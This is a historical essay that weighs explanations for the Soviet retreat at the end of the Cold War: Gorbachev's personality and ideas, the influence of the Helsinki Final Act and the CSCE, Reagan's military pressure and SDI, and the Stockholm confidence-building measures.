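### Zubok's less flattering account

The historian Vladislav Zubok agrees that the outcome depended on Gorbachev's personality but admires it less. He makes this argument in an essay for Wohlforth's *Cold War Endgame* and in his book *A Failed Empire* (2007). Zubok describes Gorbachev as a supremely confident optimist who disliked bloodshed and had no long-term strategy. In his account, Gorbachev took New Thinking so seriously that it became an aim in itself, whereas a more calculating leader would have used it to cover an orderly retreat. Gorbachev also enjoyed the company and approval of Western statesmen, which Zubok believes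 made him a poor bargainer who gave up Soviet positions in Europe for much less than they were worth.

Gorbachev's conduct in Soviet domestic politics suggests that he acted with more purpose than Zubok allows. In October 1987 he brought the Politburo a draft speech that described the Soviet system as an "authoritarian-bureaucratic model of socialism". The KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, objected to the phrase, and Gorbachev agreed to replace "model" with a weaker word. When opposition grew more open in early 1988, he responded by going further, and that summer he persuaded a party conference to approve contested elections to a new legislature. Brown calls this combination of boldness and tactical retreat Gorbachev's great political gift.

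Zubok is more convincing about Germany and the economy, where no one has found a plan that Gorbachev followed. Gorbachev may have known what he wanted to change in Moscow and what he would not do abroad, without having thought through what would come next. Both historians describe a leader to whom ideas mattered a good deal. Zubok's version leaves more room for outside influence, because in it Gorbachev valued the good opinion of Western leaders and so had a personal reason to care about the standards they held him to.

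### Where the ideas came from

Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) gives the longest history of these ideas. It follows a generation of scholars and party officials who began, in the thaw after Stalin's death, to see their country as part of a wider European civilisation that it had cut itself off from. Many could read Western books and sometimes travel because they worked in the Moscow institutes that studied foreign countries. Chernyaev and Georgy Shakhnazarov, another future aide to Gorbachev, had both worked on an international communist journal in Prague, where they met foreign communists with much freer opinions than their own.

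Brown also emphasises direct experience of the West. Alexander Yakovlev, later the most liberal member of Gorbachev's Politburo, spent ten years as ambassador to Canada and came home in 1983 more critical of the Soviet system than when he left. Gorbachev himself made several trips to Western Europe in the 1970s. Basket III encouraged such contacts, but Soviet officials and scholars of their rank had been travelling under separate arrangements before 1975. The people in English's book had formed their outlook in the 1950s and 1960s, so the Final Act can't have been its origin.

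Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is about particular policies and the people who brought them to Moscow. Soviet and Western scientists had met at the Pugwash conferences since 1957 to discuss arms control, and some of the Soviet participants later advised Gorbachev. One of them, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, helped a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers in 1986 near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which foreigners had never been able to approach. West European researchers argued that armies could be organised to hold ground but not to seize it. Evangelista shows that Soviet civilian analysts took up this proposal, and the withdrawal of tanks and river-crossing units in 1988 was consistent with it. He adds that outsiders found it very hard to get a hearing because the Soviet state was so centralised, but that policy could change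 quickly once they reached the general secretary's advisers.

The clearest case of borrowing is the phrase "common security". A 1982 report by an international commission under Olof Palme, the Swedish politician, used it to argue that adversaries with nuclear weapons could achieve security only together. Georgy Arbatov, the director of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States, helped to write the report as a member of the commission, alongside Western politicians such as Cyrus Vance and Egon Bahr. He later advised Gorbachev, who declared soon afterwards, at the 1986 congress, that security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual. Nobody has documented a comparable link between the Final Act and Gorbachev's views on nuclear weapons.

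The CSCE more plausibly influenced Gorbachev on human rights. In "Human Rights Ideas, the Demise of Communism, and the End of the Cold War" (2005), Daniel Thomas argued that the Helsinki norms had reached reformers inside the Soviet Communist Party as well as dissidents outside it. This argument linked the norms to Soviet policy, which his earlier account of the Helsinki groups had not done, and offered a reason for the political relaxation, which economic decline doesn't explain.

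But Soviet reformers could also take the language of rights from the official doctrine of socialist human rights, which Brezhnev and Chernenko had each restated in a book in the early 1980s. Richardson-Little and colleagues describe how, during that decade, hardliners kept using the doctrine as propaganda while reformers used it against the bureaucracy. The Soviet bloc's governments planned a Socialist Declaration of Human Rights to strengthen their position abroad, and reformers used the project to argue for democratisation at home. Gorbachev could therefore connect human rights with democracy and still believe that he was improving socialism.

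Gorbachev made roughly this point to George H. W. Bush at Malta in December 1989. The Americans had described openness, pluralism and free markets as Western values. Yakovlev asked why these values were Western, and Gorbachev said that they belonged to all humanity. Bush replied, correctly, that this had not always been the Soviet position. The socialist doctrine had existed for about twenty years without freeing anyone from a labour camp, so it explains the reformers' vocabulary better than it explains their decision to act on it.

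The CSCE did at least train some of the people who carried out the new policy. Anatoly Kovalev, who led the Soviet team that negotiated the Final Act in Geneva, became first deputy foreign minister in 1986, and Gorbachev later sent him to Oslo to accept his Nobel Peace Prize. But Kovalev had also been a deputy minister throughout the repression of the Helsinki groups, and his knowledge of the Final Act made little difference until he had a leader who wanted to use it.

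### Belief, justification or price

The Final Act could have affected Gorbachev's decisions in three ways, and each should have left different evidence:

- As a source of his beliefs. He or his advisers should have taken the commitments seriously before 1985, or in private when no foreigner was listening. They should also have acted on them when nobody was offering anything in return.
- As a justification. He should have had some other reason for a decision and cited the Final Act to colleagues who needed persuading.
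- As an external demand with a price attached. Concessions should have followed Western requests, come shortly before important meetings, and stopped near the point at which Western governments were satisfied.

The evidence is good, but much of what historians know about Gorbachev's Politburo comes from notes that his allies Chernyaev, Medvedev and Shakhnazarov took and later published. Memoirs are also a problem, because a retired reformer may remember becoming a convinced democrat earlier than he did. Secret memoranda by officials who disliked the reforms are therefore especially useful.

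Little evidence suggests that Gorbachev's beliefs came from the Final Act. In his memoirs he traces his doubts to earlier experiences, including the arrest of both his grandfathers in the 1930s and a visit to Czechoslovakia in 1969, where factory workers did not want to speak to him. At university he had been close friends with Zdeněk Mlynář, later a leader of the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement that Soviet troops crushed in 1968.

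His early conduct in office also counts against the idea. In February 1986 he told the French communist newspaper *L'Humanité* that the Soviet Union had no political prisoners and that Sakharov had broken the law. The Soviet delegation to a CSCE meeting on human rights in Ottawa in the spring of 1985 was instructed to demonstrate the Soviet Union's leading role in the field by stressing economic and social rights. Gorbachev spoke of a "common European home" based on the principles of the Final Act, but von Saal thinks that until about 1987 the phrase was more propaganda than policy.

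The jamming of foreign radio shows how the Final Act could serve as a justification. According to the diary of Politburo member Vitaly Vorotnikov, Gorbachev told the Politburo on 25 September 1986 that jamming had to stop because it violated Basket III, and nobody contradicted him. In a secret letter of the same date, Chebrikov and Yegor Ligachev, the leading conservative in the Politburo, argued instead that it was hardly possible to jam broadcasts properly across the whole country and that trying to do so cost a great deal. They recommended ending the jamming of the BBC and the Voice of America and using the spare equipment to jam Radio Liberty, Deutsche Welle and the Voice of Israel more effectively.

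The government did what Ligachev and Chebrikov had advised. By May 1987 it had stopped jamming the BBC's and the Voice of America's Russian programmes, but it jammed the other three stations for another year or so. Basket III made no distinction between these broadcasters, so it can't have determined which of them Soviet citizens were allowed to hear. The Soviet delegation in Vienna announced the change to the other CSCE states, but the government didn't tell its own citizens. Gorbachev may well have meant what he said about Basket III, but here he was using it to support a measure that his conservative colleagues already wanted in order to save money.

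There is much more evidence that the Soviet Union made human-rights concessions to get something in return. At the CSCE meeting in Ottawa, the Soviet delegation accepted a list of imprisoned dissidents for the first time. At the one in Bern in spring 1986, it settled 36 cases of divided families and let 117 people emigrate. In 1987 and 1988, American officials handed over lists of people who wanted to leave just before important bilateral meetings, and made progress on arms control depend on the Soviet response. Jewish emigration rose from under 1,000 in 1986 to about 8,000 in 1987 and 19,000 in 1988.

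Party officials discussed these trade-offs openly among themselves. Soon after the Vienna meeting opened in November 1986, Gorbachev asked the Politburo to reconsider Soviet emigration practice, because otherwise the West would not believe in Moscow's new interest in human rights. In December 1987 several independent groups planned a human-rights seminar in Moscow, with guests from the Helsinki network. The Central Committee's staff advised against banning it, partly because Gorbachev was about to meet Reagan in Washington. The authorities harassed the organisers but let the seminar go ahead.

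The terms of the prisoners' release also suggest that Gorbachev was thinking of foreign opinion. By the end of 1987 the authorities had released more than half of the political prisoners whose names were known in the West. They pardoned them without admitting that the convictions had been wrong, and asked each for a written promise to give up "antisocial" activity. A government that had come to believe in Principle VII would have had no reason to demand that promise.

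Sakharov's return from Gorky in December 1986 is harder to classify. According to Chernyaev, Gorbachev had long found the banishment shameful. The Vienna meeting had opened the month before. On 8 December Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow Helsinki Group sentenced in 1981, died in prison after a long hunger strike for the release of political prisoners. The historian Roy Medvedev believes that Marchenko's death persuaded Gorbachev to act at once. Shame, the Vienna meeting and Marchenko's death could all have contributed. Gorbachev may have been ashamed of the banishment for some time but acted only when a scandal abroad made it urgent.

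Western governments had been presenting lists of prisoners since the Belgrade meeting, and Brezhnev and Andropov had mostly ignored them. As an essay in *Time* points out, Reagan's presidency overlapped with four Soviet leaders, and East-West relations did not improve until the last, Gorbachev, took office. He responded to the lists because he wanted arms agreements. His reasons for wanting them had little to do with Helsinki, but the CSCE influenced what he had to do to get them.

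His views, and those of the people around him, seem to have changed after his policy did. At the end of 1987 the party set up an official human-rights commission under Fyodor Burlatsky, a well-known liberal journalist, with secret instructions to neutralise the independent groups. To gain recognition abroad, Burlatsky had to talk to the Western Helsinki committees, who passed on those groups' demands. Within months he had adopted some of them, including a revision of the criminal code, and his commission was calling itself a legal opposition to the bureaucracy. In the summer of 1988 the party conference that approved contested elections also recognised human rights as universal, which official doctrine had always denied. This is close to what Risse and Sikkink predict when a government makes a concession for tactical reasons and then has to deal with the consequences.

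Von Saal concludes that the CSCE helped Gorbachev carry out his reforms but did not cause them. She thinks he would have seen the need for change without it, but could hardly have overcome conservative resistance to his measures. This probably overstates the CSCE's role in 1986 and 1987. The conservatives had already agreed to the partial end of jamming, and Gorbachev's office gave him the authority to release prisoners and dismiss opponents.

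She has a stronger case from 1989, when he had given part of that authority to an elected legislature and needed arguments that would win votes there. That January, the Politburo declared the document agreed at Vienna a binding basis for further reform. Deputies and officials then cited it while drafting laws on the press, religious freedom and the right to leave the country, and the phrase "Vienna formula" appears often in their debates. The Supreme Soviet debated the press law, and the Vienna formula with it, in the last week of November 1989, two weeks after the Berlin Wall opened. The press law passed in 1990 and the law on leaving the country in May 1991.

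## Did Western military pressure force the Soviet retreat?

Gorbachev released political prisoners partly because he wanted arms agreements with the West. One explanation is that he wanted them because the United States and its allies had made the military competition too expensive for Moscow. The political scientist Beth Fischer uses the term "triumphalism" for the simplest form of this view, that Reagan won the Cold War by building up American forces and threatening the Soviet Union. Lossi 36's *Reagan Shmeagan*, a review of her book on triumphalism, questions whether historians need this view corrected, since most of them already name several causes. Some politicians may need the correction more. *Roundtable XXIV-6* (Sayle, Bateman and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews of recent work on Reagan, reports that in 2022 the former secretary of state Mike Pompeo called for a new version of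 Reagan's missile-defence programme because he believed the first had helped bring down the Soviet Union.

### The case for pressure

The pressure began before Reagan took office. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. In December 1979 the NATO governments agreed to offer talks on limiting such missiles and, if the talks failed, to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. This became known as the dual-track decision. Of the 572 missiles, 464 were cruise missiles, which fly low to avoid radar, and 108 were Pershing IIs, which could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes.

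Reagan then accelerated an increase in military spending that Carter had started. By 1985 the Pentagon's budget was almost twice its 1980 level, according to *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*. In March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), meant to find ways of shooting down Soviet missiles in flight. He also armed guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan and the Soviet-backed government in Nicaragua.

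Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) presents these measures as parts of a secret master plan. According to the summary in The Moscow Times' *Did Reagan Plot the End of The Cold War?*, the plan also included driving down the world oil price in 1985 and sabotaging the pipelines that carried Soviet energy to Western Europe. Schweizer relied mainly on interviews with Reagan's national security staff, who knew what they had intended but had no direct knowledge of why the Politburo acted as it did. They also had an obvious interest in crediting their own policy.

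The oil claim is especially doubtful. Saudi Arabia had cut its output by about three-quarters since 1980 to hold up the price, so it had its own reason to stop holding back production. After the price collapsed, Vice President Bush flew to Riyadh in April 1986 and argued for stability because American producers were suffering.

*The Final Act* (2018), by the historian Michael Cotey Morgan, argues that Gorbachev brought Soviet policy into line with the Helsinki principles. In a review of the book, Francis Sempa, a lawyer who writes on geopolitics, replies that geopolitics "determined the end game". He points out that during détente, Moscow backed North Vietnam's conquest of the South, sent Cuban and East German forces to Africa, deployed new missiles and invaded Afghanistan. In his view, Reagan's military build-up then stretched Soviet resources to breaking point, helped by aid to anti-communist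 guerrillas, support for Solidarity and cheap oil.

His list for the 1970s is good evidence that the Final Act did not restrain Soviet foreign policy in its early years. The list has no bearing on whether Reagan's policies did so later, and the short book review doesn't trace how those policies affected any decision in Moscow.

### What the American directive asked for

The administration's written policy was more cautious than Schweizer's master plan. The main directive was the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), usually known as NSDD-75, which Reagan signed on 17 January 1983. According to the State Department, the historian Richard Pipes, then on Reagan's staff, drafted it. The directive called for resisting Soviet expansion abroad, putting pressure on the Soviet system at home, and negotiating on the basis of strict reciprocity. American forces were to be modern enough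 that Soviet leaders would never see an advantage in attacking. The government would also keep advanced technology out of Soviet hands and keep the burden of occupying Afghanistan heavy.

The same directive allowed trade with the Soviet Union in "non-strategic areas, such as grains". The exemption is strange if the aim was economic warfare, because grain was the import the Soviet Union needed most. Reagan had already lifted Carter's grain embargo in 1981, and his government signed a new long-term sales agreement in August 1983.

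Pipes's text called for promoting pluralism inside the Soviet Union "within the narrow limits available to us". It warned against expecting a rapid breakthrough and described the next five to ten years as uncertain. Soviet politics had moved in roughly the desired direction by 1989, well within that period. That counts in the policy's favour, though the change could have had little to do with it.

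NSDD-75 also told American diplomats to keep raising human rights and to resist Soviet attempts to return to an agenda dominated by arms control. Sempa treats geopolitics and the ideas in the Final Act as rival explanations, but Reagan's government used both, and the CSCE was one place where it raised human-rights cases.

### Did Moscow try to keep up?

If the Western build-up exhausted the Soviet Union by forcing it to compete, Soviet military spending should have risen faster after 1980. The CIA (1981) estimated that this spending had grown by about 4 per cent a year for fifteen years and forecast similar growth until 1985. That forecast soon looked too high. In *Soviet arms budget stirs debate in US*, Kaplan (1983) reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was telling Congress that Soviet spending had grown by 5 per cent a year, but that CIA analysts had concluded that growth since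 1979 was well below that.

By March 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency put the growth at about 2 per cent a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. They estimated that weapons purchases had grown by only about 1 per cent a year from 1975 to 1981, but still disagreed widely about the next three years, which matter most here.

The CIA estimated the dollar cost of each country's military programmes in 1983 at $235 billion for the Soviet Union and $204 billion for the United States. The gap had been closing because American costs were growing faster and Soviet costs more slowly. We would expect the reverse if Moscow had been racing to keep up. Defence took about the same share of Soviet output as it had in 1965. The burden was very heavy, but nearly all of it existed before Reagan took office.

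These figures are all uncertain. Harrison's *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* examines a 1982 document that implies much higher Soviet spending than any earlier estimate, but the document may not be authentic. Even if it is, Reagan could not have caused most of that spending, because he had been president for barely a year.

Pressure could still have mattered without raising Soviet spending. Soviet leaders may have worked out what matching the American programmes would cost and decided not to try. Marshal Yazov's remark that the country lacked the strength to keep opposing NATO is consistent with this. If this explanation is right, Soviet records should show leaders worrying about the future cost. Records on SDI are the best place to look, since it relied on the kinds of technology in which the Soviet Union was furthest behind.

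### What Moscow did about SDI

Soviet officials have contradicted one another about SDI. Gorbachev said in 1999 that his experts had thought it unworkable and had known how to neutralise it. The historian Melvyn Leffler doubts that SDI was decisive, but he acknowledges in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that many Soviet officials and officers have said the opposite. Both groups had reasons to shade their accounts, because Gorbachev's allies did not want to look as if they had been forced to retreat, and his critics did not mind making them look that way.

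Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses better evidence. It draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the party secretary for the defence industry, who kept copies of official documents and notes he made at the time. They show that Soviet leaders denounced SDI in public in 1983 but took little account of it in planning. The commission that oversaw the arms industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of that year, and none of the meetings dealt with Reagan's announcement. A group under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov studied lasers and similar weapons and concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

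The defence industry, which hoped for contracts, was more enthusiastic. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the leadership approved two large programmes that resembled SDI, one for ground-based missile defences and the other for weapons in space. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed to deploy its own system. Most of the projects were years old, and their managers had relabelled them to secure money.

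This policy changed after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for cheaper ways to defeat an American defence. By July 1987 the engineers had a detailed list:

- engines that burned for a shorter time, so that American weapons had less time to hit a rising missile
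- missiles that rotated, so that a laser could not keep heating one spot
- decoys and manoeuvring warheads
- a missile that would split into as many as ten separate stages early in its flight, to multiply the targets
- simple rockets to destroy the satellites on which the American system would depend

Most of these measures used proven technology, and the Soviet Union never had to adopt the ones for its missiles. Meanwhile, the space weapons lost political support. Engineers had been hurrying to launch Skif-DM, a test model of a laser battle station, but in February 1987 officials cancelled its weapons experiments, apparently to protect the arms talks. Skif-DM flew in May and crashed because of a software error, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

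Podvig finds no sign that the Soviet response to SDI added much to the strain on the economy, or that Moscow ever considered giving up missiles in exchange for limits on SDI. He thinks Moscow wanted the reductions anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. The events of 1987 support him, because at the end of February Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, although Reagan had conceded nothing. Andrei Sakharov, back from exile for two months, had urged this at a public forum in Moscow two weeks earlier. He may not have persuaded Gorbachev, but his advice rested on the same judgement as the engineers' work, that a space shield would be easy to defeat.

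Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on SDI as his experts grew more confident that the Soviet Union could cope without them. A defender of SDI could argue that he gave in out of fear of the technology, but then we would expect him to have insisted on limits for as long as he could. SDI may have added to a general sense that the country was falling behind, but the documents suggest that its main effect on the negotiations was to delay them.

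### The missiles in Europe and the war in Afghanistan

NATO's missiles are the best evidence that pressure worked. Podvig notes that Soviet engineers went to great lengths to ensure that Moscow's defences could detect and intercept the Pershing II. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Soviet leaders refused, and seem to have hoped that the West European peace movement would stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. The movement failed to stop it, and the first missiles arrived in November 1983.

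The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was close to Reagan's original offer. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. It is hard to see why any Soviet leader would have agreed to this if NATO had had no missiles to remove. Yet Moscow first responded to the NATO deployment by moving more of its own missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The American missiles gave Gorbachev something to bargain for, but his predecessor had faced them too without bargaining.

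American aid to the Afghan resistance reached several hundred million dollars a year and surely made the Soviet occupation more expensive. The most famous weapon, the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, arrived too late to explain the decision to leave. The resistance first used it in September 1986, but Gorbachev had told the Politburo in October 1985 that he wanted to get out, and he publicly called the war a "bleeding wound" in February 1986. He still let his generals try for a military solution before withdrawing. Foreign aid had been raising the cost of the war for years, and that cost was probably one reason for his decision.

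### The years of greatest pressure

If pressure was enough to change Soviet policy, the change should have begun when pressure was at its height.

| Year | Western policy | Soviet conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | American military spending rises sharply | Moscow presses Poland's leaders to suppress Solidarity |
| 1982 | Washington sanctions companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, then lifts the sanctions | The KGB finishes breaking up the Moscow Helsinki Group |
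| 1983 | NSDD-75; SDI; first missiles deployed | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, killing 269; Moscow walks out of the nuclear talks |
| 1984 | Missile deployment continues; Reagan calls for dialogue | Moscow boycotts the Los Angeles Olympics; in November it agrees to resume talks |
| 1985–86 | Summits at Geneva and Reykjavik | Gorbachev takes office; he first expands military programmes, then offers deep cuts |
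| 1987–88 | Congress holds down the Pentagon's budget | INF Treaty; withdrawal from Afghanistan begins; Gorbachev announces the cut of half a million troops |

History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* stresses this sequence and argues that the early American policy only provoked Moscow into adding to its forces. Fischer goes further in *The Myth of Triumphalism*, arguing that Soviet reformers had wanted to escape the arms race for decades and that Reagan's hard line made it harder. The July 1985 programmes are an example, because SDI gave the defence industry an argument that Gorbachev's new government could not yet answer.

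Pressure might also have worked slowly, by persuading the Politburo that it needed a different kind of leader. But if, as Aliyev recalled, none of them knew that Gorbachev was a reformer, they can't have chosen him to make concessions. The change of personnel mattered more by accident. Zubok explains in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that only the general secretary and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, dealt with the details of nuclear policy. Ustinov died in December 1984, and Chernenko, the general secretary, died in March 1985.

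### Reagan's turn to negotiation

Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) argues that Reagan changed course in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, largely because he feared nuclear war. That fear grew after a NATO exercise in November 1983 alarmed some Soviet officials, who thought it might be cover for a real attack. Reagan wrote that he was surprised to learn that many top officials in Moscow were genuinely afraid of America. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* takes the opposite view, that he was a shrewd strategist who had wanted victory and thought it possible.

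"Reversal" is probably too strong, because negotiation had been one of NSDD-75's three elements a year earlier, but the emphasis did change. In November 1983 Jack Matlock, who had taken over Pipes's job, began holding Saturday breakfasts at which Reagan's senior officials discussed policy toward the Soviet Union. According to Leffler, they agreed that the United States should not seek military superiority, challenge the legitimacy of the Soviet system or try to bring it down. They also thought that exploiting Soviet weakness would stiffen resistance to change.

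Reagan announced the new approach in a speech on 16 January 1984. He chose the day before the CSCE's conference on military confidence-building opened in Stockholm, where his secretary of state, George Shultz, was due to meet Gromyko. The nuclear talks had all stopped by then, so the CSCE meeting gave the two foreign ministers a place to talk when they had few other opportunities. This is a smaller contribution than Morgan claims for the Final Act, but it is easy to document.

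Dialogue did not transform Soviet policy in 1984 either. Podvig finds that Moscow returned to the nuclear talks that November after Washington had agreed to include space weapons, but with essentially the same positions it had held in 1983. The timing therefore counts against the idea that Reagan's goodwill was enough, just as it counts against coercion. Neither coercion nor goodwill achieved much until the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to respond.

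Leffler argues that Reagan mattered once Gorbachev was in power. Reagan told his advisers not to make Gorbachev "eat crow" and to avoid talk of winners and losers. He kept offering to share SDI technology, which his own officials thought absurd. At Reykjavik he pleaded with Gorbachev to allow SDI testing as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, but his aide Chernyaev believed it was then that Gorbachev became convinced he and Reagan would eventually reach agreement.

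Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist also helped, because Gorbachev could expect the Senate to approve any treaty Reagan signed. The Senate never approved the arms treaty Carter signed in 1979, but it approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Leffler describes Reagan as Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner". "Indispensable" is hard to prove, since another president might have negotiated just as well, but Leffler is right that few of Reagan's advisers would have trusted Gorbachev so early.

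### Firmness and dialogue together

Many recent historians avoid choosing between the two. In the volume that Sayle and colleagues discuss, Elizabeth Charles and James Graham Wilson describe Reagan as staying tough with Moscow while reaching out to its leaders. William Inboden's *The Peacemaker* gives Reagan's strategy more credit for the outcome. Jonathan Hunt, reviewing the book in the diplomatic historians' newsletter *Passport* (2023), objects that many of the causes lay inside the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

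Shultz summarized the policy as realism, strength and negotiation. Leffler replies that Dean Acheson, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger would have described their policies the same way. A formula that American governments had followed for decades can't by itself explain why the Cold War ended in the late 1980s. It might still describe conditions that Gorbachev needed, and the INF Treaty fits that account well. NATO's missiles gave him a reason to negotiate, and after his talks with Reagan he had grounds to believe that an agreement would hold.

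The timing does not show that pressure had no effect, because the same pressure can produce a walkout under one leader and a treaty under another. A test that looks only at 1981–84 would miss any effect that depended on who was in charge in Moscow. It does rule out the claim that pressure would have produced the retreat under any leader.

Coercion is also a weak explanation for the Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe. Gorbachev had less need of the region as a buffer once he stopped expecting an invasion, but military pressure should have made him fear one more. Also, by the time he announced the troop cuts in December 1988, the money Congress approved for the Pentagon had been falling in real terms for three years.

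## What did military confidence-building contribute?

Gorbachev became more willing to give up Soviet positions in Europe once he stopped expecting a Western attack. The CSCE's confidence-building measures aimed to reduce the fear of attack on both sides by showing each what the other's forces were doing.

By NATO's own account, the allies wanted confidence-building measures in the Final Act because Moscow tended to put military pressure on other European countries and because its military activities were hard to interpret. Neither superpower was enthusiastic. Darilek, in *East–West Confidence-Building*, gives most of the credit for the measures to the neutral countries, which resented having no seat at the separate talks between the two alliances on troop cuts in Central Europe.

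### How notice and inspection work

An army preparing to attack looks much like an army preparing for an exercise. In both cases, units leave their barracks, draw fuel and ammunition, and gather in the field. A neighbouring government has to guess which it is seeing. Either mistake is dangerous, because the government may respond too late to a real attack or mobilise against one that nobody has planned.

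If governments announce their exercises weeks ahead, a large unannounced force stands out. Observers can check that an exercise matches its description, and inspectors can visit a place where their government suspects unannounced activity. Darilek points out that an attacker must then either follow the rules, which slows its preparations and risks discovery, or turn the inspectors away, which warns the intended victim. The superpowers already had satellites that could spot large troop concentrations. Most of the 35 states did not, so they had more to gain from the measures.

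Critics of the early measures objected that announcing a military exercise can reassure people who ought to be worried. A government could give notice, invite observers and then attack. Notice also does little to prevent intimidation, because a government that moves troops to frighten a neighbour wants the neighbour to know about them.

### The 1975 rules in the Polish crisis

The Final Act called for 21 days' notice of large manoeuvres, but it gave states no right to inspect them and did not limit their size.

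These rules did little to hinder Soviet planners. In late 1980, a few months after Solidarity's founding, the General Staff prepared an exercise called Soyuz-80. The CIA later described it as cover for an intervention in Poland by 15 divisions, due to begin on 9 December. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, told allied officers that the political leadership would decide whether to go ahead. He added that Moscow would probably announce the exercise under the Final Act, but with less than 21 days' notice, which the Act allowed for manoeuvres arranged at short notice. The intervention never happened, and historians disagree about how close it came, but the plan shows that the critics' worry about false reassurance was realistic.

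The following March, NZPA-Reuter's *’Pact armies prolong Polish exercises* reported that more troops had joined manoeuvres in and around Poland that should have ended the week before. NATO (1981) judged that such manoeuvres implicitly violated the Final Act's principles on the use of force, non-intervention and self-determination. These principles were a firmer basis for complaint than the confidence-building measures, which did not prohibit exercises meant to intimidate.

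The best-known breach came with Zapad-81, a Soviet exercise held from 4 to 12 September 1981 in the western Soviet Union. The British government told Parliament that Moscow gave notice only in the most general terms and left out details that the Final Act specified (Hansard, 1982). Soviet press reports suggested that about 100,000 troops took part. Moscow invited no observers and did not answer Western requests for more information. NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981) recorded that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany gave no notice of any exercises between May and mid-October. NATO had no reports of other major exercises in Eastern Europe in those months, so the lack of notices isn't evidence of cheating.

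Solidarity's first national congress opened in Gdańsk on the second day of the Soviet exercise Zapad-81. A complete notice would have given NATO more information about the forces involved, but it would hardly have made the exercise less threatening to the delegates.

Moscow's refusal to invite observers was typical. NATO sources told the Los Angeles Times in January 1987 (*The World*, 1987) that the Warsaw Pact had invited Western observers to nine manoeuvres that year, more than in the previous ten years combined. So Western officers saw very few Soviet-bloc exercises at first hand for most of the period when East-West relations were bad.

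### From Madrid to Stockholm

France proposed a conference on European disarmament in January 1978, and the Madrid follow-up meeting agreed on its terms in September 1983. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* uses British, French and American archives to follow the negotiations. The Madrid mandate called for measures that were militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and that covered all of Europe as far as the Urals. Moscow had wanted vaguer terms, and favoured the conference mainly because it hoped to use it against NATO's missile deployment.

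When the conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, the nuclear talks and the talks on troop cuts had both stopped. James Goodby, who then led the American delegation, called Stockholm "the only game in town". France had persuaded its partners to send their foreign ministers, and during the opening week Gromyko agreed with Shultz to resume the troop talks. Kosaka thinks that without this meeting the hostility of late 1983 might have lasted months longer. That is plausible, though Reagan had already decided to soften his approach.

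For the first eighteen months, the delegations argued mainly about what the conference was for. NATO proposed information exchanges, notice of military activities, observers and inspection. The Warsaw Pact proposed declarations, including a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and a treaty renouncing force. West European governments suggested that the West reaffirm the principle of not using force in return for the East accepting concrete measures. Reagan endorsed the idea publicly in June 1984.

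The trade benefited the West because it also influenced the wording of the reaffirmation. Under the final text, states must refrain from force against any state, whether or not they "maintain with that State relations of alliance". The Soviet Union had asked for a statement on force, and the one it signed contradicted the Brezhnev Doctrine.

The superpowers dominated the talks in 1985, when they wanted progress to announce at their Geneva summit. When their relations cooled again in early 1986, Britain and West Germany drafted a compromise. It dropped NATO's demand that states exchange information about where their forces were stationed. Because the two governments did not expect to get on-site inspection, the draft offered stronger rules for observers instead. The delegations did most of the detailed bargaining in the last three weeks, after long months of what the Los Angeles Times' *Europe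 Security Pact Approved* (1986) called "tedious inertia".

One dispute was about how to ration inspections. NATO had sixteen members and the Warsaw Pact seven, so a limit on how many inspections each country could request would have favoured NATO. The conference instead limited how many each country had to accept. The delegates settled the threshold for notice last, at 13,000 troops, halfway between NATO's figure of 6,000 and the 20,000 the Warsaw Pact had suggested in 1985. The mandate required the conference to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and adopted the agreement on 22 September.

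### What the new rules required

The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) contains the full text, which came into force on 1 January 1987. The main changes were these:

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that need notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; at least 3,000 troops for an amphibious landing or parachute drop |
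| Other troop concentrations | Notice optional | Notice at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 kilometres of the European frontier | As far as the Urals |
| Observers | Host decides | Compulsory invitation at 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Annual calendar | None | Due by 15 November for the following year |
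| Limits on large exercises | None | None above 40,000 troops unless in the annual calendar; none above 75,000 unless announced by 15 November two years before |
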